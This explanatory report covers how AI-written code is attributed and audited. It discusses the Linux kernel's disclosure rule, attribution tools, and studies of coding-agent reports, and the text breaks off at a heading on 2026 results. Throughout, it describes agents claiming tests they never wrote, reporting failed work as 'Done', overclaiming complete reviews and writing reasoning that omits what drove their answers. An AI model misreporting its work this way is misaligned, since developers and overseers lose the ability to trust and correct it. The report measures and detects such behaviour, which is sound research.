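| Recommendation or voluntary scheme | Bhave and colleagues' proposal; SLSA, a framework for securing how software is built | A note in each commit of how far AI was involved; a record of how a package was built |

Individual projects can set stricter rules for their contributors. The Linux kernel, for example, asks contributors to name the AI tools they used.

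### How ready companies are for an audit

Cloudsmith, which sells a service for storing and tracking software packages, surveyed companies for its 2026 *Artifact Management Report*. According to ITPro, 93% of respondents said their organisation used AI-generated code, more than twice as many as the year before, and 74% said they would struggle to produce a complete report quickly in a surprise audit. Only a quarter of engineering teams automatically generated and checked a software bill of materials with every build.

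Cloudsmith profits if companies worry about this, and ITPro doesn't give the number of respondents or how Cloudsmith chose them, so the percentages may not hold for other companies. The 74% is also limited evidence about tracing AI-generated code, because the survey asked about the versions, origins and security records of artifacts, which are the packages and other files that companies build, store and release. A company could have all of that information ready for the auditor and still not know which lines of `retry.py` an agent wrote.

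## Can a line of code be traced to the model and prompt that produced it?

A developer can declare that a model wrote a piece of code, the developer's tools can record it while the model works, or a program can try to guess it later from the code itself. Only the tools' records routinely lead back to a prompt, and they exist only if the recording software was running during the session.

### The Linux kernel's disclosure rule

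The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, relied on declarations for most of 2026. Contributors email their changes, called patches, to the maintainers of the relevant part of the kernel. In June 2025, the kernel developer Sasha Levin gave a talk about a patch he had generated with a language model, which surprised the maintainer who had accepted it. *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (Corbet, 2025) describes the argument that followed. Levin and another developer proposed that such patches carry a tag, a labelled line at the end of the commit message that stays in the project's history.

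Supporters mostly wanted the tag so that they could investigate patches later. Kees Cook thought it would help people find every patch that a particular tool had created. Steve Rostedt wanted to look for patterns in the bugs a tool introduced, and Laurent Pinchart was thinking of copyright problems. Jakub Kicinski objected that the information mattered only during review, so a permanent tag was "just free advertising" for the tools. Konstantin Ryabitsev preferred to put the information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches. The developers also disagreed about how much AI help should require disclosure. Levin asked whether code completion should, and Rostedt suggested a rule that covered any algorithm the AI had created.

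The kernel's leading maintainers reached a consensus at their annual summit in December 2025, and Levin wrote it up as a policy document. Patches made with a model's help were supposed to carry an `Assisted-by` tag naming the agent and the model version. Agents were not allowed to add a `Signed-off-by` tag, which certifies that a contributor has the right to submit the code. The person submitting the patch had to review the AI's code and add their own `Signed-off-by` tag.

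Agents didn't reliably follow these rules on their own. Phoronix's *Linux Kernel Developers Consider Adding AGENTS.md To Help Guide AI/LLM Agents* describes a test of two agents. One signed off its own patch and used its own style of attribution, and the other added no attribution. Both complied once instructions in the project's files pointed them to the kernel's documentation.

Even a correct tag couldn't show which lines the model had written, because it covered a whole commit. It could identify the model, but it didn't include the prompt.

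### Why the maintainers gave up on the tag

In July 2026 Jeff Layton proposed removing the requirement, in a mailing-list thread titled *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution*. Pinchart (2026) quotes his reasons: not everyone complied, the tag advertised proprietary AI companies, and it wasn't clear why the project wanted the information.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior maintainer, answered that the project should get people to comply. According to the exchange quoted by Layton (2026), he didn't care which tool a contributor named, as long as he knew when reviewing the patch that a model was involved. Another reviewer in the thread used this information to decide how to review a patch and how urgently. He needed it when the patch arrived, but it didn't have to be in a tag. One defender of the rule pointed out that people break every kernel rule, and asked whether the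 project should drop all of its rules.

Hildenbrand (2026) made the more practical complaint that he couldn't tell from the tag how the contributor had used the model, which was what he cared about. A patch could carry the same tag whether a model had corrected the grammar of a comment or written the whole patch.

Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants: simplify attribution*, put forward Christian Brauner's proposal to shorten the tag to `Assisted-by: LLM`, without the agent and model names. This dealt with the advertising but also removed the information Cook and Rostedt had wanted, since nobody could use the short tag to find all the patches from one tool. Ryabitsev suggested a variant that would have answered Hildenbrand, such as `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`, and reported that it was easy to teach an agent to write it. Corbet also mentioned that at least one maintainer was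 deleting the tags before accepting patches.

Even so, use of the tag was rising fast. LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, found only 31 tagged commits in version 7.0. For version 7.3, it counted 1,884 among the 18,533 changes accepted up to the seventh test release, or about 10%, according to Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026). That count covers nearly all of version 7.3, which had 18,765 changes when it came out on 18 October, as Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reports in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*.

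Nobody knows how many of the other 90% also involved a model. One maintainer, Dave Airlie, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use one, though not necessarily for every patch. If half of all patches were AI-assisted and every tag was truthful, an untagged patch would still have a 44% chance of being AI-assisted, against 50% for a patch picked at random, so a reviewer would learn very little from a missing tag.

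At their summit in Prague on 8 October 2026, the maintainers agreed to drop the requirement. Linux Stans reports that some contributors had never read the rule, while others knew it and kept quiet, partly because they feared a backlash. Corbet told the meeting that the project should either enforce the rule or abandon it. But enforcement would have required proof, and a contributor to the July debate had already said that people could deny using a model, however obvious its use looked.

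The next day, Levin sent a patch to remove the rule. Kroah-Hartman now supported removal, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), though the change had not been merged by 16 October. Pinchart still wanted the project to set clear expectations, even if some people ignored them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, replied that contributors have to understand their code, whatever tools they use. His standard concerns whether someone can justify a change, and doesn't help anyone trace its origin.

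The maintainers still want to know how contributors made a patch, but they now suggest explaining this in the cover letter. Reviewers read the cover letter when they need that information. A later maintainer who runs `git blame` will find the commit, but would have to search the mailing list's archive for the original discussion because the cover letter is an email.

The blog post *Corporate Linux* (LPAR, 2026) criticises the decision because, if the kernel gets worse, it will be hard to tell whether AI-written code is to blame. The post also argues that the kernel's licence will become unenforceable in the United States, where AI output can't be copyrighted, because nobody will know which parts people wrote. That probably goes too far, since the kernel contains decades of code that predates these models. In any case, the tag never showed which lines of a commit came from a model.

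The kernel's contributors don't seem unusual. Albu and colleagues cite two studies from 2025, Kraishan's *The AI attribution paradox* and Kashif, Liang and Tahir's *On developers' self-declaration of AI-generated code*, as evidence that few developers explicitly credit AI tools, especially after editing the output. This is a particular problem for tracing because a developer who has reworked the AI's code may honestly regard it as her own.

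### What an automatic record contains

Software can record the origin of code without relying on anyone's memory or honesty. Several tools do this, and *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format for their records. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in coding agent, published the format in January 2026 as a draft for comment. Any company can use it.

An Agent Trace record links parts of files to the conversations that produced them. The table shows what a full record of the payments fix could contain. The last column matters most for an auditor, because a record can follow the format and still omit much of this information.

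| Field | Content for the payments fix | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| `version`, `id`, `timestamp` | Version of the format, a unique identifier, time of recording | Yes |
| `vcs` | Git, with the identifier of the commit | No |
| `tool` | Name and version of the coding agent | No |
| `path` | `payments/retry.py` | Yes |
| `url` | Link to the saved conversation | No |
| `contributor` | Type `ai`, with the name of the model | No |
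| `ranges` | Lines 41 to 70 | Yes |
| `content_hash` | A short code computed from the text of those lines | No |
| `related` | Links to other material, such as a single prompt | No |
| `metadata` | Anything else, such as a formatting program that ran afterwards | No |

The contributor can be `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`. It is `mixed` if a person edited AI code or an AI edited a person's code. If a second agent took over part of the work, the record can name a different contributor for some lines.

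The shortest valid example in the specification contains only the required fields and the label `ai`. It doesn't name a model, link to a conversation or identify a commit. A company could therefore produce a valid record for every change and still be unable to find any of the prompts. The draft's formal rules also require a version number with two parts, such as 1.0, but its own examples use 0.1.0, so a strict checking program would reject them.

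Cursor chose not to have the format cover who owns the code, how good it is, what training data influenced it, or where records should be stored.

### Tracing line 48

Suppose that line 48 of `payments/retry.py` sets the new limit, `MAX_RETRIES = 3`. A year later somebody adds 40 lines at the top of the file, so the limit moves down to line 88. The maintainer wants to know where the 3 came from. Agent Trace sets out three steps:

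1. He runs `git blame` on line 88 to find the commit that last changed it. This is still the agent's commit, because adding lines above a line doesn't change the line itself.
2. He looks up the record for that commit and that file.
3. He finds the range that contains the line, here 41 to 70, and follows its link to the conversation.

In the third step, he has to search for line 48 because the record gives positions at the time of the commit. If he searched for line 88, he would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that a person wrote the line. The `-n` option of `git blame` shows the original line number, and a well-made tool would do the conversion for him.

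If everything has worked, he now has the model's name and the developer's request to stop the duplicate charges. He can see that the agent added the limit while trying to fix that problem, which he could not have learned from the developer's name and a date. He may still not know why the agent chose 3 if nobody discussed the number.

### How Git AI keeps the link

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, collects this information as the agent works. It uses hooks, which are commands that the agent's software runs automatically at set points, such as before and after a tool call. Each time the agent writes or edits a file or runs a shell command, Git AI compares the files with their previous state and saves the difference as a checkpoint. It marks the new lines as the agent's, and any lines the developer edits between the agent's turns as the developer's.

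When she commits, Git AI combines the checkpoints into a Git note, a piece of text that Git stores alongside a commit without altering the commit. For the payments fix, the main part of the note would look like this:

```
payments/retry.py
  session_1 41-70
```

Below this, the note lists the agent, the model, the human author and a link to the session. The session itself is stored outside the repository, either on the developer's machine, in Git AI's online service or on a server the company runs.

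Keeping notes attached to commits is the difficult part. Git identifies each commit by a hash computed from its contents and history, and each note is attached to one hash. Developers often rewrite their commits before merging them. A rebase replays commits from a new starting point, and a squash combines several into one. Both create new commits, and Git doesn't normally copy the old notes to them.

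Git AI detects these operations and writes new notes to match. After a rebase it copies the attribution for the lines that remain, and after a squash it merges the attribution from the separate commits. By Git AI's own figures, this usually takes between 5 and 100 milliseconds. Its documentation claims that "attribution is never lost", but also lists known gaps, including `git mv`, which renames or moves a file, and `git filter-branch`, which rewrites a project's history in bulk.

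Git AI is now part of OpenAI, according to a banner on its website that gives no terms. OpenAI sells a coding agent, Codex, and Git AI is advertised partly as a way to compare how well different agents' code holds up. A company making that comparison may not want to depend on one of the competing vendors for the figures. The dependence is less serious because Git AI's code is open and its notes in each repository are readable, so other people can inspect how it assigns lines or write a replacement.

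### How Tracybot keeps the plan

If the developer spent an afternoon with the agent and fixed four unrelated problems, a link to the session would leave the maintainer searching the whole conversation for the retry limit. A link to a single prompt can give too little context, since that prompt may be "go ahead". Tracybot, built by Albu and colleagues, links each line to what they call a Tasklet, which groups the prompt that led to the edit with the planning prompts before it and the agent's replies.

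How Tracybot finds the planning prompts depends on the agent. OpenCode, an open-source agent, has separate planning and building modes that Tracybot can use. Claude Code and Codex don't have separate modes, according to Albu and colleagues, so Tracybot takes up to five of the session's earlier prompts that changed no files. This is a reasonable guess, but it can be wrong. If the developer had settled the retry limit seven prompts earlier, the Tasklet would leave out that prompt, and if she had asked about something unrelated in between, the Tasklet would include that question.

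Tracybot records the code by taking a hidden snapshot just before the agent edits any files and another just after, so the difference between them contains only the agent's work. The snapshots are ordinary Git commits kept outside the project's normal history, so `git log` and `git blame` don't show them. When the developer commits, Tracybot discards the snapshots that touched none of the committed files and links the rest to her commit with a note. This protects her privacy by keeping abandoned experiments on her machine, but it also means that a colleague can't see a fix the agent tried in another file and gave up on.

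Later agent edits to a line don't erase its earlier Tasklets. If an agent raises the limit to 4 in another session, the maintainer first sees the conversation that produced the 4 and can then open the one that produced the 3. He can also see Tasklets whose lines no longer exist, which `git blame` wouldn't show. If a developer has exported a Tasklet as a decision record, Tracybot marks the record as superseded once none of the Tasklet's lines remain.

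Albu and colleagues tested the design on two small groups. The first, five practitioners and two students, watched a demonstration and discussed it. They liked that it ran in the background, and they asked for attribution that took account of later human edits, which the researchers then added. The second was the 24 people who took the screenshot survey, 17 of whom gave the interface at least 4 out of 6 for being intuitive. The survey group also judged five examples of attribution, and for each of four examples, more than 83% agreed with Tracybot.

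That level of agreement suggests that the labels look sensible to programmers, though 19 of the 24 had at most two years of professional experience. It doesn't establish how often Tracybot labels lines correctly in a real project.

### When a person edits the agent's line

Suppose that, before committing, the developer changes the limit from 3 to 4 by hand. The tools disagree about who wrote line 48.

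Git AI would assign the line to her and leave the agent with lines 41 to 47 and 49 to 70. A tool that used Agent Trace could label the line `mixed`. Tracybot would compare the old and new versions of the edited block using BLEU, a measure of text similarity from 0 to 1 that researchers designed for judging machine translation. If the score is above 0.75, the block still counts as the agent's.

Standard BLEU looks at what share of the new text's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four also occur in the old text, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. If the block has 40 words and symbols and one in the middle is different, the score is

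(39/40 × 37/39 × 35/38 × 33/37)^(1/4) ≈ 0.93

and the agent keeps the credit. But if the block consists only of `MAX_RETRIES = 4`, it has just three words and symbols. The new version shares no run of three with the old one, so the score is 0 and the credit passes to the developer. The same edit can therefore produce opposite labels, depending on how much surrounding code the tool compares.

The threshold works well for minor changes, such as new spacing in a long function, but badly when a single character matters a great deal. In the 40-word case, a maintainer who asked about the 4 would find a conversation about a 3, and the label would name an agent that never proposed the 4.

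Some of Tracybot's survey participants found labeling code as either human or agent too simple and asked for layers of authorship. For line 48, the record would show that the agent wrote the line and the developer later changed the number to 4. Such a record would be more useful than any single label, because the maintainer would know to read the conversation to understand the code's structure and to ask the developer about the 4.

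### Where else the link breaks

**Tools without hooks.** If the developer asked a chatbot in her browser for a retry function and pasted in the answer, Git AI would record the new lines as hers because no agent had marked them. Tracybot also attributes every line it hasn't linked to an agent to a human, and it doesn't check for other AI-written code. In these records, "human" means only that no supported agent was detected writing the line. Agent Trace's label `unknown` would be more accurate, but to apply it consistently, a tool would need other evidence of which lines people typed themselves.

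Statistics drawn from such records will therefore understate how much of a company's code came from a model if its developers often paste code from chatbots. Declaration has an advantage here because the developer knows what she pasted. She can also mention help that produced no code, such as a design she worked out with a chatbot and then coded herself.

An agent sometimes changes code by writing and running a script, for example to rename a function in 200 files. Cursor lets each tool decide how to attribute these changes, but recommends crediting the agent and suggests comparing the files before and after the script runs. Git AI does roughly this with its checkpoints after shell commands. The method fails if the developer later runs the agent's script herself, because the changes then happen outside any tool call.

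A simple comparison can also wrongly credit the agent with a person's work. If the agent runs a formatter on all of `retry.py`, the comparison may attribute to it every line whose spacing changed, including lines written years ago.

If somebody moves the retry function to a new file, plain `git blame` shows the commit that moved it. Git has options that search for moved and copied lines, and Agent Trace offers the content hash for the same purpose. A tool can hash the function in its new location and look for a match in the old records. Because the hash covers all of lines 41 to 70, the match fails if even one character changes, for example when a developer fixes a typo while moving the function.

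Git doesn't download notes by default when someone copies a repository. Git AI and Tracybot both synchronise theirs, but an auditor who copies the repository without either tool will get the code but not its attribution, and might wrongly conclude that nobody kept records. Merges through a website such as GitHub can also lose attribution, because the site creates the new commit on its own server, where the developer's copy of Git AI isn't running.

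The note may outlast the session it points to. If the session was on the developer's laptop and the company wiped the laptop when she left, the maintainer can learn which model wrote line 48 but not what the prompt was. A company that wants to trace code to prompts needs to keep the conversations for as long as it keeps the code.

### Guessing authorship from the code

Without a declaration or record, someone could still try to tell from the code whether a model wrote it. Programs that do this are called detectors, and they usually learn from examples of human-written and AI-written code. Git AI's developers reject detection as "an anti-pattern", programmers' term for a common but bad solution.

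The line `MAX_RETRIES = 3` contains no clue to its author, since any programmer or model might write it. A longer passage contains more evidence for a detector to use, but people edit AI-written code, formatting programs make everyone's code look alike, and companies release new models whose output the detector wasn't trained on. An accuracy figure measured on whole, unedited programs from last year's models may therefore be much too high for a small edit made today.

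A detector's flags are also more likely to be wrong when few changes come from AI. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written changes and wrongly flags 10% of human ones, and a company runs it on 10,000 changes. If half of the changes came from a model, it flags 4,500 correctly and 500 wrongly, so one flag in ten is a mistake. If only a tenth came from a model, it flags 900 correctly and 900 wrongly, so half of the flags are mistakes. The developers who wrote the wrongly flagged changes would have no easy way to prove that they hadn't used AI.

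Even a perfect detector might identify the model but couldn't recover the prompt, because the prompt isn't in the code. A detector is probably most useful as a check on the other methods. A company could run one on the lines its records attribute to people, pick out the files with unusually many flagged lines and ask the developers how they wrote them. If several mention the same chatbot, the company has found a tool that its records don't cover.

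## Does the agent's summary match the work it did?

A maintainer who traces line 48 back to its session could read all 22 tool calls, but will probably read the agent's summary instead. In the payments fix, that summary mentions tests the agent never wrote. Studies comparing such self-reports with diffs and action logs have found false or unsupported claims in anywhere from under 2% to more than a third of them. The estimates differ mostly because the studies counted different things.

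### Pull request descriptions

The lowest estimate comes from Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*. They examined 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents had opened in public GitHub projects, and scored each description from 0 to 1 for how well it fitted the code change:

s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × file type + 0.3 × task type

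Scope measures whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. File type measures whether the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests or documentation, were changed. Task type measures whether the wording suits the kind of task, such as a bug fix. Two of the researchers labelled 600 pull requests by hand, and they chose 0.61 as the cut-off because it best reproduced their labels. A description that scores below this counts as a mismatch.

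Suppose the payments summary gets 0.8 for scope, 0 for file type because no test file changed, and 1.0 for task type. Its total score is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.54, which counts as a mismatch. Any summary with 0 for file type would be a mismatch, because the other two parts add up to at most 0.6. But if the agent had corrected a typo in a test file, the file-type score could rise to 1.0 and the total to 0.94, even though the agent had added no tests.

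Gong and colleagues found 406 mismatches, or 1.7%, with large differences between agents.

| Agent | Pull requests | Mismatches | Accepted, mismatches | Accepted, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 2,675 | 234 (8.7%) | 3.4% | 59.4% |
| Cursor | 682 | 31 (4.5%) | 67.7% | 73.3% |
| Claude Code | 220 | 2 (0.9%) | 50.0% | 69.3% |
| OpenAI Codex | 16,779 | 128 (0.8%) | 62.5% | 87.2% |
| Devin | 2,891 | 11 (0.4%) | 45.5% | 58.3% |

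The 1.7% is probably too low. In the hand-labelled sample, about 74% of the descriptions the method flagged were misaligned (precision 0.742), and it found only about 55% of the misaligned ones (recall 0.548). These figures imply that the method caught 23 of the sample's 42 misaligned descriptions and wrongly flagged 8 others. Correcting the 406 for both kinds of error gives 406 × 0.742 / 0.548 ≈ 550 pull requests, or 2.4%.

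Even 2.4% may be an underestimate. The researchers chose the sample to cover the whole range of scores, so it had a larger share of low-scoring descriptions than the full collection, and the method flagged about 5% of it. Misaligned descriptions with high scores, which the method misses, probably make up a larger share of the full collection than of the sample.

Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or wholly misaligned descriptions by type. Of these, 45.4% described changes the agent hadn't made, like the tests in the payments fix. Another 22.0% left out significant changes, and 18.8% contained placeholder or boilerplate text.

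Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the others. Copilot accounts for much of this gap, so the gap doesn't by itself show that reviewers notice bad descriptions and reject them. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 mismatches, and maintainers accepted almost none of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates calculated from the table are about 62% for mismatched pull requests and 82% for the others.

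Some of the rejected pull requests may have been unfinished. The researchers advise reviewers to check for an empty diff and for phrases like "I'm starting to work on it", and a maintainer would reject such a pull request however accurate its description was. Pull requests with mismatched descriptions were still accepted less often after the researchers controlled for the agent, task type and size of the change, but this doesn't establish that the descriptions caused the rejections.

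### Comparisons with human descriptions

Gong and colleagues had no human-written pull requests for comparison. Two other studies based on the same collection, AIDev, included them, and their results are more favorable to the agents.

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, compared 24,014 agent pull requests with 5,081 human ones. They measured how many words each description shared with its diff, and used two language models to estimate how similar the description and diff were in meaning. Agents' descriptions scored slightly higher on every measure. Average similarity in meaning was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people with one model, and 0.83 and 0.78 with the other.

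Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, had more mixed results. They generated a commit message from each diff and compared it with the real one. Agents' messages came closer than people's, with a median similarity of 0.72 against 0.68. But when they compared each pull request's description with its commit messages, agents scored 0.86 and people 0.88. They conclude that agents describe single commits well but are less good at summarizing several.

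These results don't rule out a small share of plainly false descriptions, because similarity depends mostly on topic. The payments summary and the diff are both about retries, so they would probably score as similar with or without the words "added tests". Gong and colleagues also tried a similarity model, which flagged 60% of all the pull requests. On the hand-labelled sample, only about 8% of its flags were right.

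Ogenrwot and Businge included only merged pull requests, a filter that would remove about 72% of Gong and colleagues' mismatches. Pham and Ghaleb's comparison of whole pull requests compares one piece of the agent's writing with another, so an agent that wrote "added tests" in both places would score well. They acknowledge that their measures may not fully capture factual correctness. The two studies are decent evidence that agents write about the right subject as reliably as people do, but they don't establish that the agents' individual claims are true.

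All of these agent pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, according to Pham and Ghaleb, so the rates for particular agents are out of date.

### How much of a session the report covers

A closing message can also describe work that doesn't appear in the diff, such as test runs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' closing messages with their action logs in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions with 355,942 tool calls. They calculated three things for each session with the necessary records.

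**Omission** is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions mentioned / actions in the log)

Suppose the payments log contains 20 file reads, one edit and one test run. The summary mentions only the edit and the test run, so omission is 1 − 2/22 ≈ 0.91. This is close to the average of 0.906 across 5,115 sessions, where reports mentioned about one action in eleven on average.

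**Recoverability** is how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. A language model is given only the report and lists the kinds of action it implies, such as reading, writing or running something. The researchers compare this list with the log using F1, a score that is high only if the list is both correct and complete. The payments summary implies two writes (the limit and the tests) and one run. Two of these three actions match the log, which has 22 entries, so F1 is 2 × 2 / (3 + 22) = 0.16. The average F1 was 0.20.

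**Drift toward the plan**, which the researchers call repair, measures how much more closely the report matches what the agent said it would do than what it did. They turn the plan, the log and the report into sequences of types of action. They then take the share of the report's steps that appear in the same order in the plan and subtract the share that appear in the same order in the log. Suppose the agent had planned to edit the limit, write tests and run them. All three of the report's steps match the plan, but only two match the log, so drift is 3/3 − 2/3 ≈ 0.33.

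Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median drift of the report toward the plan was zero. But drift rose as agents departed further from their plans. The report usually resembled the log more closely than the plan when the agent had followed its plan exactly, and the abandoned plan more closely than the log when the agent had departed furthest from it. The lengths of the three sequences explained little of this.

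The method can't show that a particular claim is false, because it counts both writing a test and editing a comment as writes. But it suggests that developers have the most reason to read the log when an agent changed its approach during the session.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims the log supported, but their method failed validation. They used simple rules to check claims that named a file or command, and a language model to judge most of the others. When they checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand, they agreed with only 56%. Kappa was 0.185, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model marked 67% of the sampled claims as supported, compared with only 36% in the hand check.

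The researchers therefore treat their overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims only as a probable underestimate. The same model also produced some of the matches behind the omission figure of 0.906. Because it tended to give agents too much credit, the true omission figure may be higher.

### Is it a fault to leave things out?

A summary is supposed to be short, so high omission is not a fault in itself. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Since the method matches each claim to at most one action, omission for a report and session of those sizes can't be lower than 1 − 4/59 ≈ 0.93. The payments summary is no worse for skipping 20 file reads. If the agent deleted the false claim about tests, omission would stay at 0.91.

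Omission was also weakly related to how the work turned out. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

An omission matters if the missing information would change what the reader does next. SWE-chat contains 1,148 commands that are hard to undo, such as those that delete whole folders or overwrite a shared branch. Leaving one of these out of a summary could be far more serious than leaving out a hundred file reads, but the formula counts every action equally.

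Failing to report unfinished work is another serious omission, and Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested for it directly in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents running 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review. They then checked the tool calls to see which files the agents had opened. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as opened if the agent had seen a single line that appeared in no other file.

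In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file entirely. In its reports on these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have finished in 52.8% of cases, didn't mention the gap in 27.5%, and disclosed it in 19.6%. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had at least touched every file.

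Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates may not apply to a small edit like the payments fix. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) reports a much better result on small repositories with one-line instructions. It gave each of 14 combinations of model and harness 12 tasks in which a shortcut would look like finished work. Most combinations never reported a job as done after taking the shortcut.

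### False reports in everyday work

Developers complain about agents misreporting their work. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. They found 16,118, of which 22.58% involved an agent misreporting its progress, for example by claiming that a deployment had succeeded when it hadn't.

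The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of sessions or reports, and it leaves out false reports that nobody noticed. For example, a developer who believes a false report that the agent added tests won't complain, so her session won't be counted.

Tang and colleagues found that the overall rate of problems fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while misreporting's share of them grew. That share may have grown because other problems declined faster, not because agents misreported more often. Some of the growth may also come from a shift toward command-line agents, where misreporting makes up more of the complaints. When the researchers looked at command-line and code-editor sessions separately, the growth was not statistically significant in either.

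*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an estimate that doesn't depend on complaints. It checked the claims in 435 reports from randomly chosen SWE-chat sessions against the conversation and tool records. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported.

The researchers also classified 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after developers challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated the success of the work. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request it was supposed to update hadn't changed.

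The 37% and 1.7% figures differ mainly because Yang and colleagues checked individual claims, and one bad claim was enough to count against even a long report. Gong and colleagues looked only for descriptions that fit their diffs poorly overall. They could easily have missed a mistake like the push to the wrong repository, since the description may still have matched the code.

The higher figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a particular sentence, but it comes from a narrow group of developers. Everyone in SWE-chat chose to publish their sessions, and 82.9% of the sessions used Claude Code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used the same collection, and Tang and colleagues drew part of their data from it, so the three studies are not independent evidence.

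### Which claims can a program check?

A program can check many claims about actions, provided that the log is complete, but few claims about results or reasons.

| Claim | What to check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| "Reduced retries from 5 to 3" | The diff of `retry.py` | Whether a setting elsewhere overrides the limit |
| "Added tests" | New tests in the diff | Whether they test anything relevant |
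| "All tests pass" | A full test run in the log after the last edit, and its result | Whether the tests cover the fault |
| "Reviewed every file" | The file contents that tool calls returned | Whether the model took them into account |
| "Updated the pull request" | The latest commit on the pull request itself | Whether the update works |
| "Customers no longer pay twice" | Neither record settles this | Everything, until someone simulates a lost confirmation |
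| "Chose 3 because it is a common convention" | Neither record settles this | Whether convention influenced the choice |

The last claim concerns a cause inside the model, and the model's written reasoning helps only if it is faithful.

Checking a claim that "all tests pass" requires knowing whether the tests ran after the last edit. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of how well coding agents build other agents, describes a case in which GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both trial cases, although it had never run the final version. A program could catch this by comparing the time of the last edit with the time of the last run.

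Checks that are too literal can reject honest reports. For each of ten claimed fixes, an automatic check in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (2026) looked for the named piece of code and a call to it. The check confirmed six in the file the agent had named. It found the code for two more elsewhere in the project, so the agent may have done the work but named the wrong file. Ten claims are too few to estimate a rate.

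Several tools from 2026 use a language model to link claims to evidence. One is LEDGER, which Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built and tested on Codex. It saves the session's messages and tool calls unchanged. A model then groups them into steps and connects each claim to the files, commands and tests that seem to support it. A reviewer can start from the claim "all tests pass" and click through to the test run.

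In one trial, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library, and reported a single passing test run in its closing status. LEDGER showed two runs, the first covering the function's basic behaviour and the second covering a fix for missing data that the agent had added afterwards.

Kim and colleagues present only two such examples and no accuracy figures. They warn that the model may make wrong connections, so the tool keeps the original records visible. The validation failure in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study suggests reviewers should take this warning seriously.

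FaithDetector, by Yang and colleagues, has more convincing results. It gives GPT-6 Astra the report, the session record and a list of the kinds of false claim the researchers had found earlier. They tested it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. About 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful according to the researchers' own labels, and it found 87% of all the unfaithful claims. When they gave the same model the same records but only asked it to find unfaithful claims, the figures were 79% and 60%.

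Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from telling the model what to look for. The same team drew up the categories, labelled the claims and built the tool, so somebody else should test it on other sessions. Some of the tool's false alarms are pedantic. In one case it flagged a claim that installing some packages had created a particular file, because the agent hadn't confirmed that the file existed, although installation normally creates it.

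A much simpler program could catch the false claim in the payments fix by holding up any pull request whose description mentions new tests but whose diff contains none. *Assay* (2026) describes a stricter tool, which can block a change until it has up-to-date, reviewed evidence for its claims. With either one, the developer would learn before the change reached customers that the tests were missing.

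## Does the model's written reasoning show why it chose the code?

Unlike a diff or an action log, the chain of thought might show whether the agent chose 3 retries because three is a common convention, since the model writes this reasoning before the edit. Experiments show that the reasoning often contains real clues to a model's choice, but also that models regularly leave out something that changed their answer. A reader can't tell from the text alone whether the model has left something out.

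### Planting a hint

Researchers can't directly observe what caused a model's answer, so they test its written reasoning by introducing a cause themselves. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

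The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. If a hint changes 40 answers out of 100 and the reasoning acknowledges it in 10 of those 40, the rate is 25%. The rate excludes the other 60 answers because the hint had no visible effect on them.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026). They found that suggested answers swayed models whose reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, and found that the reasoning's effect on the answer varied a lot between tasks. In 2025 an Anthropic team tested two models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

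### Results from 2026

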